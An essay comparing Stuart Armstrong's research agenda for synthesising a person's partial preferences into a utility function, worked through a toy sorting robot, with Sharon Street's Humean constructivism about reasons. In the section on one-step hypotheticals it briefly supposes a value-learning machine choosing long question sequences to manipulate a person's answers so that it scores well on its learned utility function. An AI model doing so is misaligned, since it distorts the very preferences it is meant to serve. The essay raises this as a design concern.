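# Constructing a person's values: partial-preference synthesis compared with Sharon Street's Humean constructivism

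## Why a person's values might have to be constructed

On one view, no complete account of what matters to a person exists until some procedure builds one from smaller, messier attitudes. People often speak instead as if a person's values already existed in finished form, so that an observer could find them by asking or watching.

This idea appears separately in AI safety research and moral philosophy. In 2019 the researcher Stuart Armstrong published an agenda in which an AI system collects a person's many small, partly conflicting preferences and combines them into one numerical ranking of outcomes. The philosopher Sharon Street defends Humean constructivism, the view that a person has reason to do whatever follows from their own values, given the facts. Neither Armstrong nor Street appeals to values that hold regardless of what anyone cares about.

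### A diner who trades in a circle

Suppose a diner has a chocolate mousse. The waiter offers to swap it for cherry pie, and she accepts. He offers maple pie for the cherry pie, and she accepts again. Then he offers the mousse back, and she finds that she prefers it to the maple pie. Most people notice the circle at about this point and stop trading. But the dessert she ends up with depends on the one she started with. If the waiter had brought the cherry pie first, the same three preferences would have left her with the mousse. The desserts come from the Future of Life Institute's interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

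A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. No such rule fits the diner's preferences, because it would need $u(\text{cherry}) > u(\text{mousse})$ and $u(\text{maple}) > u(\text{cherry})$. Together these imply $u(\text{maple}) > u(\text{mousse})$, but her third preference is for mousse over maple.

Besides being circular, the diner's preferences can conflict, since she wants both the cake on the next table and to be thin. They can also change, and after a large main course she may not want the cake. Finally, they are incomplete. She may have no view on whether a virtual-reality cake with the right taste and no calories would do just as well until the waiter asks, and her answer may then depend on how he phrases the question. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he considers contradiction, change and manipulation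 relatively easy to deal with, but incompleteness hard. His example is an elected leader who begins to act like an autocrat. Citizens have views about resisting tyranny and about putting up with democratic results they dislike, and this case has features of both.

Armstrong's main reason for fitting such a person's preferences into a utility function is stability. Someone whose preferences go in circles can welcome each of a series of trades that together leave her worse off. Pressure of this kind tends to make people more consistent anyway, but the preferences they end up with depend on the accidental order of events. Armstrong would rather fix the ranking deliberately. His interviewer, Lucas Perry, objected that this is itself a value judgment, since a person might want the order of events to shape her preferences. Armstrong granted the point but replied that a utility function can include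 even that wish, if the values it assigns depend on what the person has encountered and when. He conceded that building such a function might lose something in practice.

### What watching cannot settle

Engineers can try to infer a person's goals from her behaviour with a family of methods called inverse reinforcement learning. Most versions assume that she acts optimally or makes only random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. An engineer would therefore have to work out from her behaviour alone both what she wants and what mistakes she makes in pursuing it.

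Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a person's behaviour alone doesn't determine her reward function. They write $R$ for the reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and $p$ for her planner, meaning everything, biases included, that turns a goal into conduct. Her behaviour is then $\pi = p(R)$. They assume the observer already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so it would learn nothing from watching her longer. Even so, every reward function fits, because for any $R$ there is some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour.

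The most awkward case needs only two lines:

- One diner wants cake and always picks the action that serves her goal best. She takes the cake.
- Another diner wants to avoid cake and always picks the action that serves her goal worst. She takes the cake.

Let $-p$ be the planner that treats each goal as $p$ would treat the opposite goal, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, which is the observed behaviour. The difference between the two diners matters to anyone who wants to help, because an assistant that mistakes the second for the first will keep bringing her cake she doesn't want.

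Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, gives an observer little reason to reject the second diner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. By this measure the second diner is hardly more complicated than the first, because adding two minus signs to a program that describes the first makes it describe the second.

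Some useless explanations also look very simple. In one, the diner has no goals, and her planner would produce the same behaviour whatever her goals were. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, so she is perfectly rational. Both take only slightly more code than a description of her behaviour, and any explanation has to contain that description in some form.

A true account of her goals and biases is probably much longer. For instance, people will pay more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A faithful account would have to record facts like these. Judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of the case without proving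 it, and they label it a conjecture. They do prove the mirror-image result, but only for programming languages in which operations such as negation are short to write. Program length depends on the language, and without this restriction someone could rig a language so that the true account came out shortest. The restriction seems fair, since nobody could rig the language in the right way without already knowing the true account.

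The observer therefore rules out the second diner by assuming that people are not systematically perverse. This is a very good assumption, but the observer did not get it from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they compare their result to David Hume's claim that facts about what is the case never yield a conclusion about what ought to be. People do read one another's wants fairly well and often agree about them. On this account, they can do so because they share such assumptions.

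The theorem limits only what an observer can infer from behaviour. A diner could have definite wants that her behaviour doesn't reveal, and evidence about her brain or how her species evolved might help narrow down what they are. The case for construction rests more heavily on the circle of desserts and the question about virtual cake, where she seems to have no overall ranking for an observer to discover.

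### Armstrong's answer, and a comment on it

Armstrong took a doctorate in geometry at Oxford and then worked on AI safety at the university's Future of Humanity Institute, partly with the AI company DeepMind. By the time of the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he had moved to the company Aligned AI, where he studied how to extend a concept when the framework around it breaks down, as physicists extended the concept of energy to relativity. He wrote the 2019 agenda while still at Oxford, and gave it about a 10% chance of leading to safe AI on its own and a 95% chance of producing ideas useful to other approaches.

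Armstrong's synthesis starts with a person's mental models. When someone imagines going to the cinema with a friend and going alone, and judges the first to be better, Armstrong counts that judgment as a partial preference, meaning one that compares two situations that differ in one respect and leaves the rest of the world fixed. The machine then weighs and combines a vast number of these preferences. Locating preferences in mental models gets around the theorem, because mental models are not behaviour. Doing so is still a normative assumption, and Armstrong presents it as one he has chosen to make.

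Armstrong also says openly that the machine constructs the utility function rather than discovering it. His reason is mostly practical. Some moral theories hold that there is a single correct set of values to discover, but none of them offers a workable method for discovering it, so it would be dangerous to build a powerful machine on the expectation that such a method will be found. Someone who believes in such values could accept this argument, and Armstrong suggests that some believers might even use the constructed function as a starting point.

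Charlie Steiner, another researcher working on how machines might learn values, drew a stronger conclusion in a comment on the agenda. He argued that human beings are clusters of atoms and have preferences only under some simplified description of those atoms. Once the designers have chosen a description and a learning procedure, no "actual preferences" remain for the AI to check its answer against. Armstrong replied that this was one reason he spoke of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one. But he suggested saying instead that people have no actual *consistent* preferences, and that the AI looks for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties.

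The added word probably matters, because on Armstrong's wording the small preferences are real and only the overall ranking has to be made. In Steiner's version, even the small preferences depend on how the observer chooses to model the person. Steiner's later essay *Goodhart* proposed that making this choice should itself look like learning how people want others to model them.

The missing standard also affects how anyone could improve such a system. In a longer reply, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner complained that the agenda relies on too many hand-designed parts. Image recognition advanced when researchers gave up hand-designed features for bigger models and more computing power, and he suspected that value learning might advance the same way. When Perry raised a similar worry, Armstrong answered that image recognition researchers know what a correct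 output looks like and can see whether a change helps. Value learning has no ideal outcome to compare the result with, so the designers have to supply some constraints themselves, such as a warning against oversimplifying.

Armstrong thinks the machine can still be wrong. He told the Future of Life Institute that he would not call a synthesised preference intrinsically wrong so long as it reflects some of what went into it. But it can be wrong from the perspective of the person it started with, if it strongly contradicts what that person would want. This is a substantial claim about what makes a value judgment mistaken, and philosophers have long disputed whether it can be a complete account.

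### Realism, anti-realism and constructivism

Realists about value hold that some things are good, or some acts right, whatever anyone thinks or feels. A realist might say that the diner has a reason to look after her health even if she does not care about it and never would. Anti-realists deny that there are such independent facts. Some conclude that no claims about value are true, and others that the truth of such claims depends on people's attitudes.

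Philosophers disagree about whether constructivism is a form of realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, constructivists accept that there are truths about what people ought to do, but hold that some idealised process of deliberation, choice or agreement makes them true. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, whereas her opponents think that a procedure is correct because it tracks facts that are there already. She calls her view a kind of realism, while other philosophers classify constructivism as anti-realist.

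John Rawls, whose work in 1980 brought the term "constructivism" into current moral theory, asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own sex, religion or social position. But his set-up already assumed that people are free and equal, and he addressed citizens who accepted those values. Constructivists who want to explain all reasons, and not only the principles of a liberal society, have to say where the first values come from, and they disagree about the answer.

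Kantian constructivists think that some values follow from any standpoint, because they come with being an agent who reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Korsgaard's version with a man called Adam, who values himself as a music teacher, an American citizen and Robert's friend. These roles give him reasons only if he endorses them on reflection. Korsgaard argues that to value himself in these roles, he has to value humanity, in himself and in everyone else. If she is right, anybody who values anything is committed to morality.

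Humean constructivists, who take their name from David Hume, reject that last step. They hold that valuing something does not by itself commit Adam to any particular further value. What he has reason to do depends on the values he happens to have, and with a different upbringing or evolutionary history he might have had different values and therefore different reasons. The two camps agree that reasons depend on a valuer's standpoint, but disagree about whether every standpoint contains a commitment to other people.

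Sharon Street of New York University is the best-known defender of the Humean form. In 2006 she drew wide notice by arguing that natural selection has deeply shaped what people value, and that a realist must explain how that influence relates to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence for people's values to be anywhere near correct. The realist could instead claim that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive those truths, but this is a scientific hypothesis and will probably lose to a simpler one, that certain attitudes helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. Street avoids the dilemma by making truths about reasons depend on the attitudes that evolution and culture have left us with. On her account, a judgment about a person's reasons is correct if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments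 about reasons.

Armstrong also tells an evolutionary story, though he calls it inspiring and untrue. In it, evolution adds planning to instinct, and then self-awareness to both. He uses the story to explain why human preferences are so messy, whereas Street uses evolution to undermine the belief that values are independent of us.

That difference arises because Armstrong is designing a procedure for a machine, while Street is explaining what makes a claim about someone's reasons true. The machine has to return an answer for any person its makers choose. Armstrong aims for an adequate result rather than an ideal one, and he is willing to fix arbitrary defaults as long as small changes to them would not lead to disaster. Street's theory would be no worse if no one could compute the answer, but an arbitrary default would be a serious flaw in it, because it would make a person's reasons depend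 on something other than that person's standpoint.

If Armstrong's procedure and Street's constructivism give different verdicts about the same person, that alone does not refute either. The difference may come from a step in Armstrong's procedure that has no basis in the person's values and is included only because the machine has to produce an answer. It may also show that Street's "what follows from a standpoint" is too loose to apply. Agreement between the two is limited evidence that they are right, because a realist would say that both went wrong at the start by building only from attitudes. Street set out her position years before Armstrong's agenda, which does not discuss her work, so any claim about where they agree is an interpretation that neither of them has offered.

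## A sorting robot: turning partial preferences into a utility function

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) applies his procedure to an imaginary robot. The robot stands in a room with a conveyor belt and four bins, and sorts blue eggs, which Armstrong calls bleggs, and red cubes, which he calls rubes. The belt moves one square to the right at each of a thousand time steps, and anything that goes off the end leaves the room for good. The robot can move around, pick up one object at a time and put it down. It was trained sloppily, so its preferences are incomplete and slightly inconsistent.

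Armstrong wanted to use a real machine-learning agent with several overlapping models of its surroundings, but he couldn't find one that was transparent enough, so he made up the robot's preferences. The example therefore can't show that the procedure works on people, but it lets readers check the arithmetic and see where something the robot never preferred enters the utility function.

### Preferences inside mental models

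The procedure first looks for partial preferences in a person's mental models. In *One step hypotheticals*, Armstrong describes such a model as a set of variables the person has in mind. Someone gossiping about her friends may think about who is sleeping with whom and which of the others have noticed. She isn't thinking about the weather, so her model doesn't specify it. If she values honesty, she may judge it worse for one friend to hold a false belief about two of the others than a true one.

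Armstrong writes this judgment as a number $J(s, s')$ for two states of the model. Its sign shows which state she prefers, and its size is the weight of the preference. Swapping the two states reverses the sign, so $J(s', s) = -J(s, s')$.

One commenter doubted even this last condition, since he might prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow. Armstrong can handle this case by treating the preference as conditional, like the wish to eat something different from what one has already eaten this week. But the commenter had two broader worries. If it is so easy to overlook a hidden condition in a preference about fruit, an AI built on this definition might overlook many more. He also suspected that nothing in the human mind really is a preference, and that people use the word for a pattern in what they do. The second worry is more damaging, because Armstrong looked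 inside mental models on the grounds that behaviour alone could not settle what a person wants.

Armstrong revised the definition of a partial preference several times in 2019. An early version compared only two values of one variable, so it couldn't express the idea that the more people smile, the better the world is. *Toy model piece #1* (2019) replaced it with an ordering that could cover any number of worlds. About six weeks later, *Toy model piece #4* (2019) changed it again, to a version Armstrong found closer to what people seem to have in their minds. A reader then asked how the new version could express a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches. Armstrong expected the final definition to come from studying how people think.

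The symbols in a preference also have to refer to something. Before a machine can act on a person's wish "I wish I was rich", it must identify what in that person's brain stands for "I" and for "rich", and what those refer to in the world. This is the symbol grounding problem, which Armstrong treats as a problem of prediction. If a variable inside the robot reliably predicts whether a rube is in front of it, that variable stands for rubes, at least well enough for this purpose.

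A symbol usually has what Armstrong calls a web of connotations, other features that go along with it in normal experience. The robot's rubes, for example, are red and have sharp edges. As long as those features occur together, it hardly matters which of them the robot's symbol tracks, but it will matter once a purple cube comes down the belt. A brain also has so many variables that some complicated combination of them will match almost anything by accident, so the designers have to restrict the candidate combinations before they start looking for meanings. In the toy model, he assumes that this work is finished.

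### Questions that leave the person as she was

At any moment, a person has very few preferences in mind. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about her taste in music, but she could recall it immediately if a friend asked. Armstrong wants to include these dormant preferences without creating new ones by asking about them.

Armstrong's solution is the one-step hypothetical, a short intervention that would make her picture a situation and judge it. It could be a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. She doesn't need to say anything aloud. Armstrong considers every such intervention that could happen within a short period, perhaps a week, and requires each one to be the first in that period, so that none builds on an earlier one. Nobody could carry this out on a real person, because after one intervention, no other could be the first in that period.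 The AI therefore has to estimate how she would have reacted to each one if it had come first.

Armstrong keeps the questions short because people's answers are easy to influence. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* describes a 1950 survey in which only 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists could report freely from the United States. When the interviewers first asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union, 73% agreed. If one earlier question can double support for a policy, a machine that chose a long series of questions could probably elicit any answers. It would have an incentive to do this if its goal were also to score well on the utility function it was learning.

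A reader asked Armstrong whether these hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice. He answered that they do a bit of both. For example, few people have a settled view on whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, and their answers may depend on the wording. He expected answers to novel questions to contradict each other more often than answers to ordinary ones. But he didn't expect them to be random, and he thought the pattern of contradictions was informative.

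*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019) shows what such a pattern might look like. A person says how much she would pay for a small violin, and her hypothetical answers vary widely. The simplest response is to take their mean, about 5.5. However, her valuations differ between morning, midday and evening, and change when the questioner accurately mentions that the violin is handmade. The machine could give the evening answers more weight because there are fewer of them. It could also try to determine whether she really cares about handmade things or just likes the word for a moment. Armstrong would let her meta-preferences help decide.

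In practice, the machine could ask her one or two questions before her attitude to the violin changed, and Armstrong says any further answers would be tainted. A commenter asked why the later answers should be tainted, since people's opinions usually improve with more thought. The objection seems right in many cases. Armstrong's restriction protects people from a questioner with an agenda, but it also excludes much of what they would have concluded by themselves after an afternoon's thought. Their considered views can still count, but only through preferences they already have about how to make up their minds.

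Some short questions also take a lot of thought to answer. During the fire at Notre-Dame, a relic said to be part of the True Cross was in danger. Suppose ten firefighters could go in and save it, with a 10% chance that all of them would die. In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong considers the relic's history, the feelings of religious people and the youth of the firefighters, and decides against sending them in. He counts the smaller judgments behind this verdict as partial preferences, along with the person's preferences about how to reason from them, but not the verdict itself. By contrast, someone who immediately thinks that no object is worth a human life has expressed a simple partial preference.

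The robot does the same thing on a smaller scale. When someone asks it to compare a rube in the rube bin with a rube on the belt, it splits the question into two comparisons, bin with floor and floor with belt.

### Grouping and generalising

The machine next groups answers that express the same preference. The robot gives slightly different weights when the same question is worded differently, so each of its preferences has a mean weight and a standard deviation. It also has a preference about every pair of floor tiles, always with a weight of 0.001. A sensible learning algorithm should treat these as noise. Armstrong concedes that he added the noise himself and then assumed the algorithm would recognise it, and he thinks this part of the example would benefit most from a real learning system.

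With a person, the machine also has to extend each group of preferences to situations she has never considered. A fear of being mugged in one alley might become an aversion to violence and theft in any possible world, though this aversion would still cover only that aspect of a world. Without some generalisation, the machine could build a utility function that agreed with every answer she gave but was useless in situations she hadn't been asked about.

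Armstrong suggested in his agenda that standard machine learning should already be able to do this. One reader objected that he valued positive conscious experiences but couldn't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind that was having one. He didn't see how standard techniques could solve this hard philosophical problem. Armstrong agreed that they couldn't yet, and treated the problem as part of symbol grounding. That is reasonable, but the toy model skips symbol grounding, so it now leaves out the hardest part of generalising.

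### From adding to fitting

Suppose the machine now has a list of weighted preferences. Armstrong proposed turning each preference into a small utility function, multiplying that function by the preference's weight, and adding the results. He expected most conflicts to end in a compromise, because a person's preferences are rarely completely opposed. Someone with both altruistic and murderous impulses, for example, might do charity work and play aggressive online games.

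In *Toy model piece #5* (2019), Armstrong showed that simple addition can go wrong even when no preferences conflict. Suppose that someone prefers A to B, B to C, A to C, B to D and B to E, all with a weight of 1. Each preference adds half a point to the better outcome and takes half a point from the worse one. A is the better outcome in two comparisons, so it scores 1. B is the better outcome in three and the worse in one, so it also scores 1. The two tie, although the person prefers A to B. If she also prefers B to some outcome F, B overtakes A. The ranking therefore depends partly on how many comparisons include each outcome.

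His replacement treats each weight as a target distance. If she prefers $H$ to $G$ with weight $w_i$, then $U(H) - U(G)$ should be close to $w_i$. The machine chooses the utility function $U$ with the smallest total misfit, which he calls its energy:

$$E(U) = \sum_i w_i \cdot \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{G <_i H} \bigl(w_i - (U(H) - U(G))\bigr)^2$$

Here $G <_i H$ means that preference $i$ ranks $H$ above $G$, and $n_i$ is the number of pairs it covers. In the example, with B fixed at 0, the best fit puts A at $2/3$, C at $-2/3$, and D and E at $-1$. The distance from A to C is $4/3$, which lies between the 1 from her direct comparison and the 2 from adding the two steps through B.

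The weight appears twice in the formula, as the target distance and as the importance of reaching it. Armstrong defends this by saying that a person with a weak preference normally sees little difference between the outcomes and isn't very concerned about their order. He accepts that other kinds of agent could have one of these attitudes without the other. People probably can too. Someone may be quite sure that one of two wines is better, and insist on ranking it first, while thinking that the difference is very small.

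A reader of the toy model raised a different problem with weights. People find it hard to use a consistent scale when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and they often don't notice when they fail. If the machine takes its weights from their answers, it will copy their mistakes. He wanted the machine to learn about such errors from other kinds of evidence.

### The robot's numbers

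The robot's preferences about where objects should go have these mean weights:

| Preference | Rubes | Bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| Floor over belt | 2 | none |

Armstrong made the weights for bleggs 3 lower in each case, because the robot doesn't feel as strongly about them. This would give $-1$ for the last row, but weights can't be negative, so the robot doesn't have that preference. The robot also has a preference, with weight 1, against any object on the belt moving one square to the right.

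The weights for rubes don't fit together. The step from the wrong bin to the floor is worth 12 and the step from the floor to the right bin is worth another 12, but the robot values the whole distance at 20. To find the best compromise, put the floor at 0 and let $x$ be the utility of a rube in the rube bin. The two smaller weights are equal, so a rube in the blegg bin must have utility $-x$. The energy is then

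$$20(20 - 2x)^2 + 12(12 - x)^2 + 12(12 - x)^2,$$

which is smallest when $208x = 2176$, so $x$ is about 10.46. This lies between 10, which is half of the large gap, and 12. It is closer to 10 partly because the preference with weight 20 has more influence on the fit. The same calculation for bleggs gives about 8.60.

Let $V_r$ be 1 for each rube in the rube bin and $-1$ for each rube in the blegg bin, and let $V_b$ do the opposite for bleggs. The robot's first utility function is

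$$U = 10.46\,V_r + 8.60\,V_b + V_c,$$

where $V_c$ collects everything to do with the belt. None of the robot's three comparisons about rubes and bins survives exactly. It reported a gap of 20 between the bins and now has one of 20.92, while its two gaps of 12 have shrunk to 10.46. The figure of 10.46 is the machine's own, and the robot never expressed it. But the order of the three places is the order that the robot gave, so a designer could reasonably call this an approximation of its preferences.

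The formula distorts preferences more when they run in a circle, like the diner's preferences about dessert. If all three have the same weight, the best fit gives the mousse, the cherry pie and the maple pie the same utility. If instead the weights are 3 for cherry over mousse, 2 for maple over cherry and 1 for mousse over maple, the fit puts maple slightly above cherry and mousse well below both, which reverses her weakest preference. The method in *Toy model piece #1* would have treated all three desserts as equal in either case, because it collapsed every circle within a preference to a single point.

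### Bleggs on the belt

The robot would rather have a rube on the floor than on the belt, but it has no preference that compares the two places for a blegg. It only dislikes a blegg on the belt moving to the right. This sets the differences in utility between the belt's four squares and the world outside the room at one point per step, but no preference connects these five outcomes to the others.

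The energy formula gives a single answer only for outcomes linked by a chain of comparisons. To compare outcomes in separate groups, Armstrong chose to give every group the same average utility. For the blegg the average is 0, so its utility on the four squares is 2, 1, 0 and $-1$ from left to right, and $-2$ once it leaves the room. This makes a blegg on the first square count as better than a blegg on the floor. Armstrong remarks that the common-sense values would run from 0 down to $-4$.

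The mistake does little harm to the robot. It can lift objects off the belt, so in most cases only the penalties for losing them (2 for a blegg and 4.44 for a rube) matter. The same rule could be much worse for a person. A commenter on *Toy model piece #1*, where the rule already appears, imagined someone with two preferences. When everyone has enough food and shelter, she would like more social connection. If she is living in extreme poverty, she would prefer to be in a country with a good safety net. No comparison links the good worlds with the bad ones, so the procedure would rate them as equally good on average.

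Armstrong replied that a third preference, for having one's needs met over living in extreme poverty, would fix this. That works for poverty, because nearly everyone has the preference and a short question would reveal it. It doesn't help with the blegg, because the machine has already looked for a comparison between belt and floor, and the robot doesn't have one.

The rule also depends on how finely the machine divides up the world. Another commenter showed that adding copies of a third world, differing only in the position of one atom, could make the July method reverse the order of two worlds. Armstrong answered that such a faint preference should count separately and have a very low weight. But extra squares on the belt matter as much to the robot as the existing ones. With eight squares instead of four, the first square would be worth 4 instead of 2, although the robot's preferences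 about each step and about the floor would be the same.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be compared on a common scale. This objection applies here because a utility function has to place every pair of outcomes on one scale. If the person has no view on how two outcomes compare, the designers supply the numbers.

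### What the robot prefers about its preferences

Armstrong next gives the robot two meta-preferences, one of which happens to remove the odd numbers. The first, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. The second, with a weight of 1, is that the robot's preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other.

A meta-preference raises or lowers the weights of other preferences, and the machine then fits the utility function again. Only two preferences don't involve the bins: the preference for a rube on the floor over a rube on the belt, with a weight of 2, and the dislike of movement to the right, with a weight of 1. Subtracting the meta-preference's weight of 2 from each leaves nothing, so $V_c$ disappears, along with the favorable value assigned to bleggs on the first square. The meta-preference can remove a penalty of 4.44 because it reduces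 the weights that went into the calculation, which were small.

The wish for symmetry moves each weight one point towards its counterpart. The weights for rubes fall from 20, 12 and 12 to 19, 11 and 11, while those for bleggs rise from 17, 9 and 9 to 18, 10 and 10. Minimising the energy again gives roughly

$$U = 9.84\,V_r + 9.22\,V_b.$$

The two halves are closer than before but still unequal. With a weight of 1.5 or more, the meta-preference would have made them identical.

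This repair works only because Armstrong gave the robot the right meta-preference. A robot without it would keep its odd liking for bleggs on the first square. He also places the wish for symmetry on the same scale as the wish to have a rube in its bin, and for a robot he can choose the numbers. With a person, somebody would have to measure how strongly she wants her preferences to be more symmetrical, in the same units as her preferences about dinner. One-step hypotheticals might give a rough answer, but people's answers to such questions seem likely to be unstable.

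To avoid circularity among meta-preferences, Armstrong orders them and lets each one affect only those below it. A higher place in the order doesn't make a preference stronger, so someone's vague wish to live up to a formal standard of behaviour need not overrule her love for a particular person. She may also have synthesis meta-preferences, about how her preferences are combined, and global meta-preferences, about the result as a whole. The designers use the global ones when they build or check the procedure, because it is hard to assign a weight to a fear that the outcome might be terrible in some way nobody has described.

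### Being generous and reading books

So far, a gain on one preference can always make up for a loss on another. Armstrong thinks this is fine for preferences about the world. He cares about reducing both poverty and the risk of human extinction, and he wouldn't mind if all his efforts went to whichever did more good. He also wants to be generous and to read interesting books, but he would certainly complain if he never read again, however generous he became. He calls these identity preferences, because they concern what sort of person he is.

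For such preferences he proposed a smoothed minimum, which depends mostly on whichever preference is doing worst. If $U_G$ measures how generous he has been and $U_R$ how much he has read, the combined value is

$$\frac{\lambda_G e^{-U_G}}{e^{-U_G} + e^{-U_R}}\,U_G + \frac{\lambda_R e^{-U_R}}{e^{-U_G} + e^{-U_R}}\,U_R,$$

where $\lambda_G$ and $\lambda_R$ are ordinary weights. Set both to 1 and suppose that a year of reading without any generosity scores $U_R = 4$ and $U_G = 0$. The combined value is only about 0.07. A year that scores 2 on each has a value of 2. Simple addition would give 4 in both cases.

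Armstrong separates the two kinds mainly out of caution. Identity preferences seem more fragile to him, and a machine that traded them off freely might satisfy everything a person wanted from the world while leaving little of the person. He didn't regard either formula as final. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, he described both as attempts to capture how people balance their preferences, and suggested that the AI copy how people actually do it. The AI would have to find out how much of one thing a person would give up for another when she already had plenty of the first, or hardly any. People are seldom in all of these situations, so the AI would again have to rely on hypothetical questions.

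The toy model also includes an identity preference. A second robot joins the first, and they sort objects in the same room. The first robot says beforehand, when asked, that it doesn't care which of them does the sorting, so the model adds their scores. During the work, it turns out to want to do at least as well as the second robot. Armstrong represents this by the smaller of twice its own score and the sum of both scores, with some smoothing. If the first robot's score is 30 and the second's is 50, these are 60 and 80, so the total is 60. Another point for the first robot raises the total by 2, and another point for the second adds nothing. Once the first robot has caught up, a point from either counts equally.

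The robot was therefore wrong about what it would want. The machine needs a default for such cases, which could favour either the present estimate or the later preference. A meta-preference can override the default. For example, if the robot strongly prefers to go by what it will want during the work, but wrongly expects that to be the simple sum, the machine uses the correct formula.

Armstrong treats some human mistakes in much the same way. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the procedure records being happy and respected as what he wants. If he is deluded about what the relationship would bring, the AI would steer him away from it. So the procedure can correct a person's beliefs about the facts, including facts about their own future wishes, and uses their other preferences to decide what follows from the correction.

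### After the toy model

Armstrong published the full toy model in October 2019 and noted that there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. *Ultra-simplified research agenda* followed in November. *A possible preference algorithm*, from April 2021, links back to the toy model. His later work on concept extrapolation, which he discussed with AXRP in 2022, addresses the kind of question the sorting robot leaves open, such as whether a purple cube counts as a rube.

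It is unclear whether anyone has run the whole procedure on a real person's preferences. Parts of it are easy to imitate. *Inferring utility functions* describes a small experiment, separate from Armstrong's programme, that used a neural network to fit a utility function to a set of comparisons. A commenter pointed out that with so few possible inputs, a plain table of values would have worked. He thought the hard part of preference learning was gathering the preferences. The toy model partly supports this, since its fitting step takes a few lines of algebra, while Armstrong supplied the grounded symbols and the weights by hand.

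*Constructive Alignment*, a later paper by Kanwal and Tran, also builds on the idea that preferences are constructed. It starts from evidence that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including with adaptive technology, and treats alignment as a problem of governing how those preferences develop over time. Armstrong's procedure instead takes a person at one moment and tries to disturb her as little as possible. If Kanwal and Tran are right, an AI that stays with her for years will keep changing the preferences it was supposed to record.

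## Ann, who counts blades of grass: what follows from a person's own standpoint

Armstrong's procedure has to collect many preferences before it can rank anything, but on Street's view, one value and one fact about the world can be enough to give someone a reason. Her example is Ann, who values counting blades of grass above all else and sees no reason to buy a calculator. Street thinks Ann's own values give her a reason to buy one anyway. Schwartz and Velasco (2018) add, in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, that a calculator would help Ann total her counts from previous days.

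### A reason Ann doesn't recognise

Under Street's 2008 definition, a fact X is a reason for a person A to do Y because the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons" (quoted in Greif, *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, 2025). For example, the fact that calculators add up large numbers reliably is a reason for Ann, who counts blades of grass, to buy one. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, calls this a subjectivist view because Ann's reasons depend on what she happens to value.

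When one of Ann's judgments about reasons is tested, her standpoint consists of all her other judgments about reasons. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, stresses that no judgment is permanently exempt from testing. Unlike Rawls, who took some values as given, Street lets a person test any of her values against the rest.

A creature with only one value has nothing to test it against. Street imagined two simple organisms, one that values its survival and one that values its death. Neither value is correct or incorrect. But if both come across a poisonous plant, the organism that values survival has a reason to leave it alone, even if it can't tell that the plant is poisonous, and the one that values death has a reason to eat it. Greif leaves open whether anything can be a mistake relative to a value that is neither correct nor incorrect.

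Street worked out the argument most fully for a traveller who judges that he has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, when flying is the only way to do it. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, breaks her reasoning into four steps:

1. If he knows that flying is the only way, and has all this clearly in mind, he must also judge that he has a reason to fly.
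2. If he doesn't know that flying is the only way, he still has a reason to fly by his own lights.
3. The judgment that he has a reason to fly therefore withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of his other judgments.
4. He therefore has a reason to fly.

The second step lets people have reasons they don't recognise. Street takes this step by claiming, in a passage quoted in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, that anyone who judges that he has reason to reach an end thereby judges that he has reason to take the means, "whatever those may be". This stretches the word "judging", since the traveller might sincerely deny that he has any reason to go near an airport. Sankaran makes the claim easier to accept with the case of a thirsty woman who has never heard that water is H₂O. She might say that she has no reason to drink H₂O, but her own view that she has reason to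 drink water commits her to having one.

### Judging and wanting

The first step depends on a claim about what judging is. Suppose the traveller says that he must get to Rome at once, that he needs a plane ticket to do so, and that he has no reason to buy one. According to Street, either he doesn't genuinely judge that he must get to Rome, or he doesn't genuinely judge that he has no reason to buy the ticket. She compares him to a "parent" who has no children, who is not a parent at all, rather than a bad one.

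Accepting that one has a reason to take the necessary means to one's end is therefore a constitutive requirement, a condition for making a normative judgment at all. The traveller has to accept only that he has some reason to buy the ticket, and he may also think there are reasons against it.

Another constitutive requirement is that nobody can judge, at the same time and in full awareness, that a fact both is and isn't a reason to do something. Sankaran records a further rule from Street's 2008 paper. If Ann thinks that only the number of blades could be a reason to choose one lawn over another, she can't also treat the view from the lawn as a reason while recognising that a view is not a number of blades.

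Street needs these rules to be constitutive. If "take the means to your ends" were advice that people ought to follow, it would be a normative truth that nobody's judgments had produced, and she holds that there are none.

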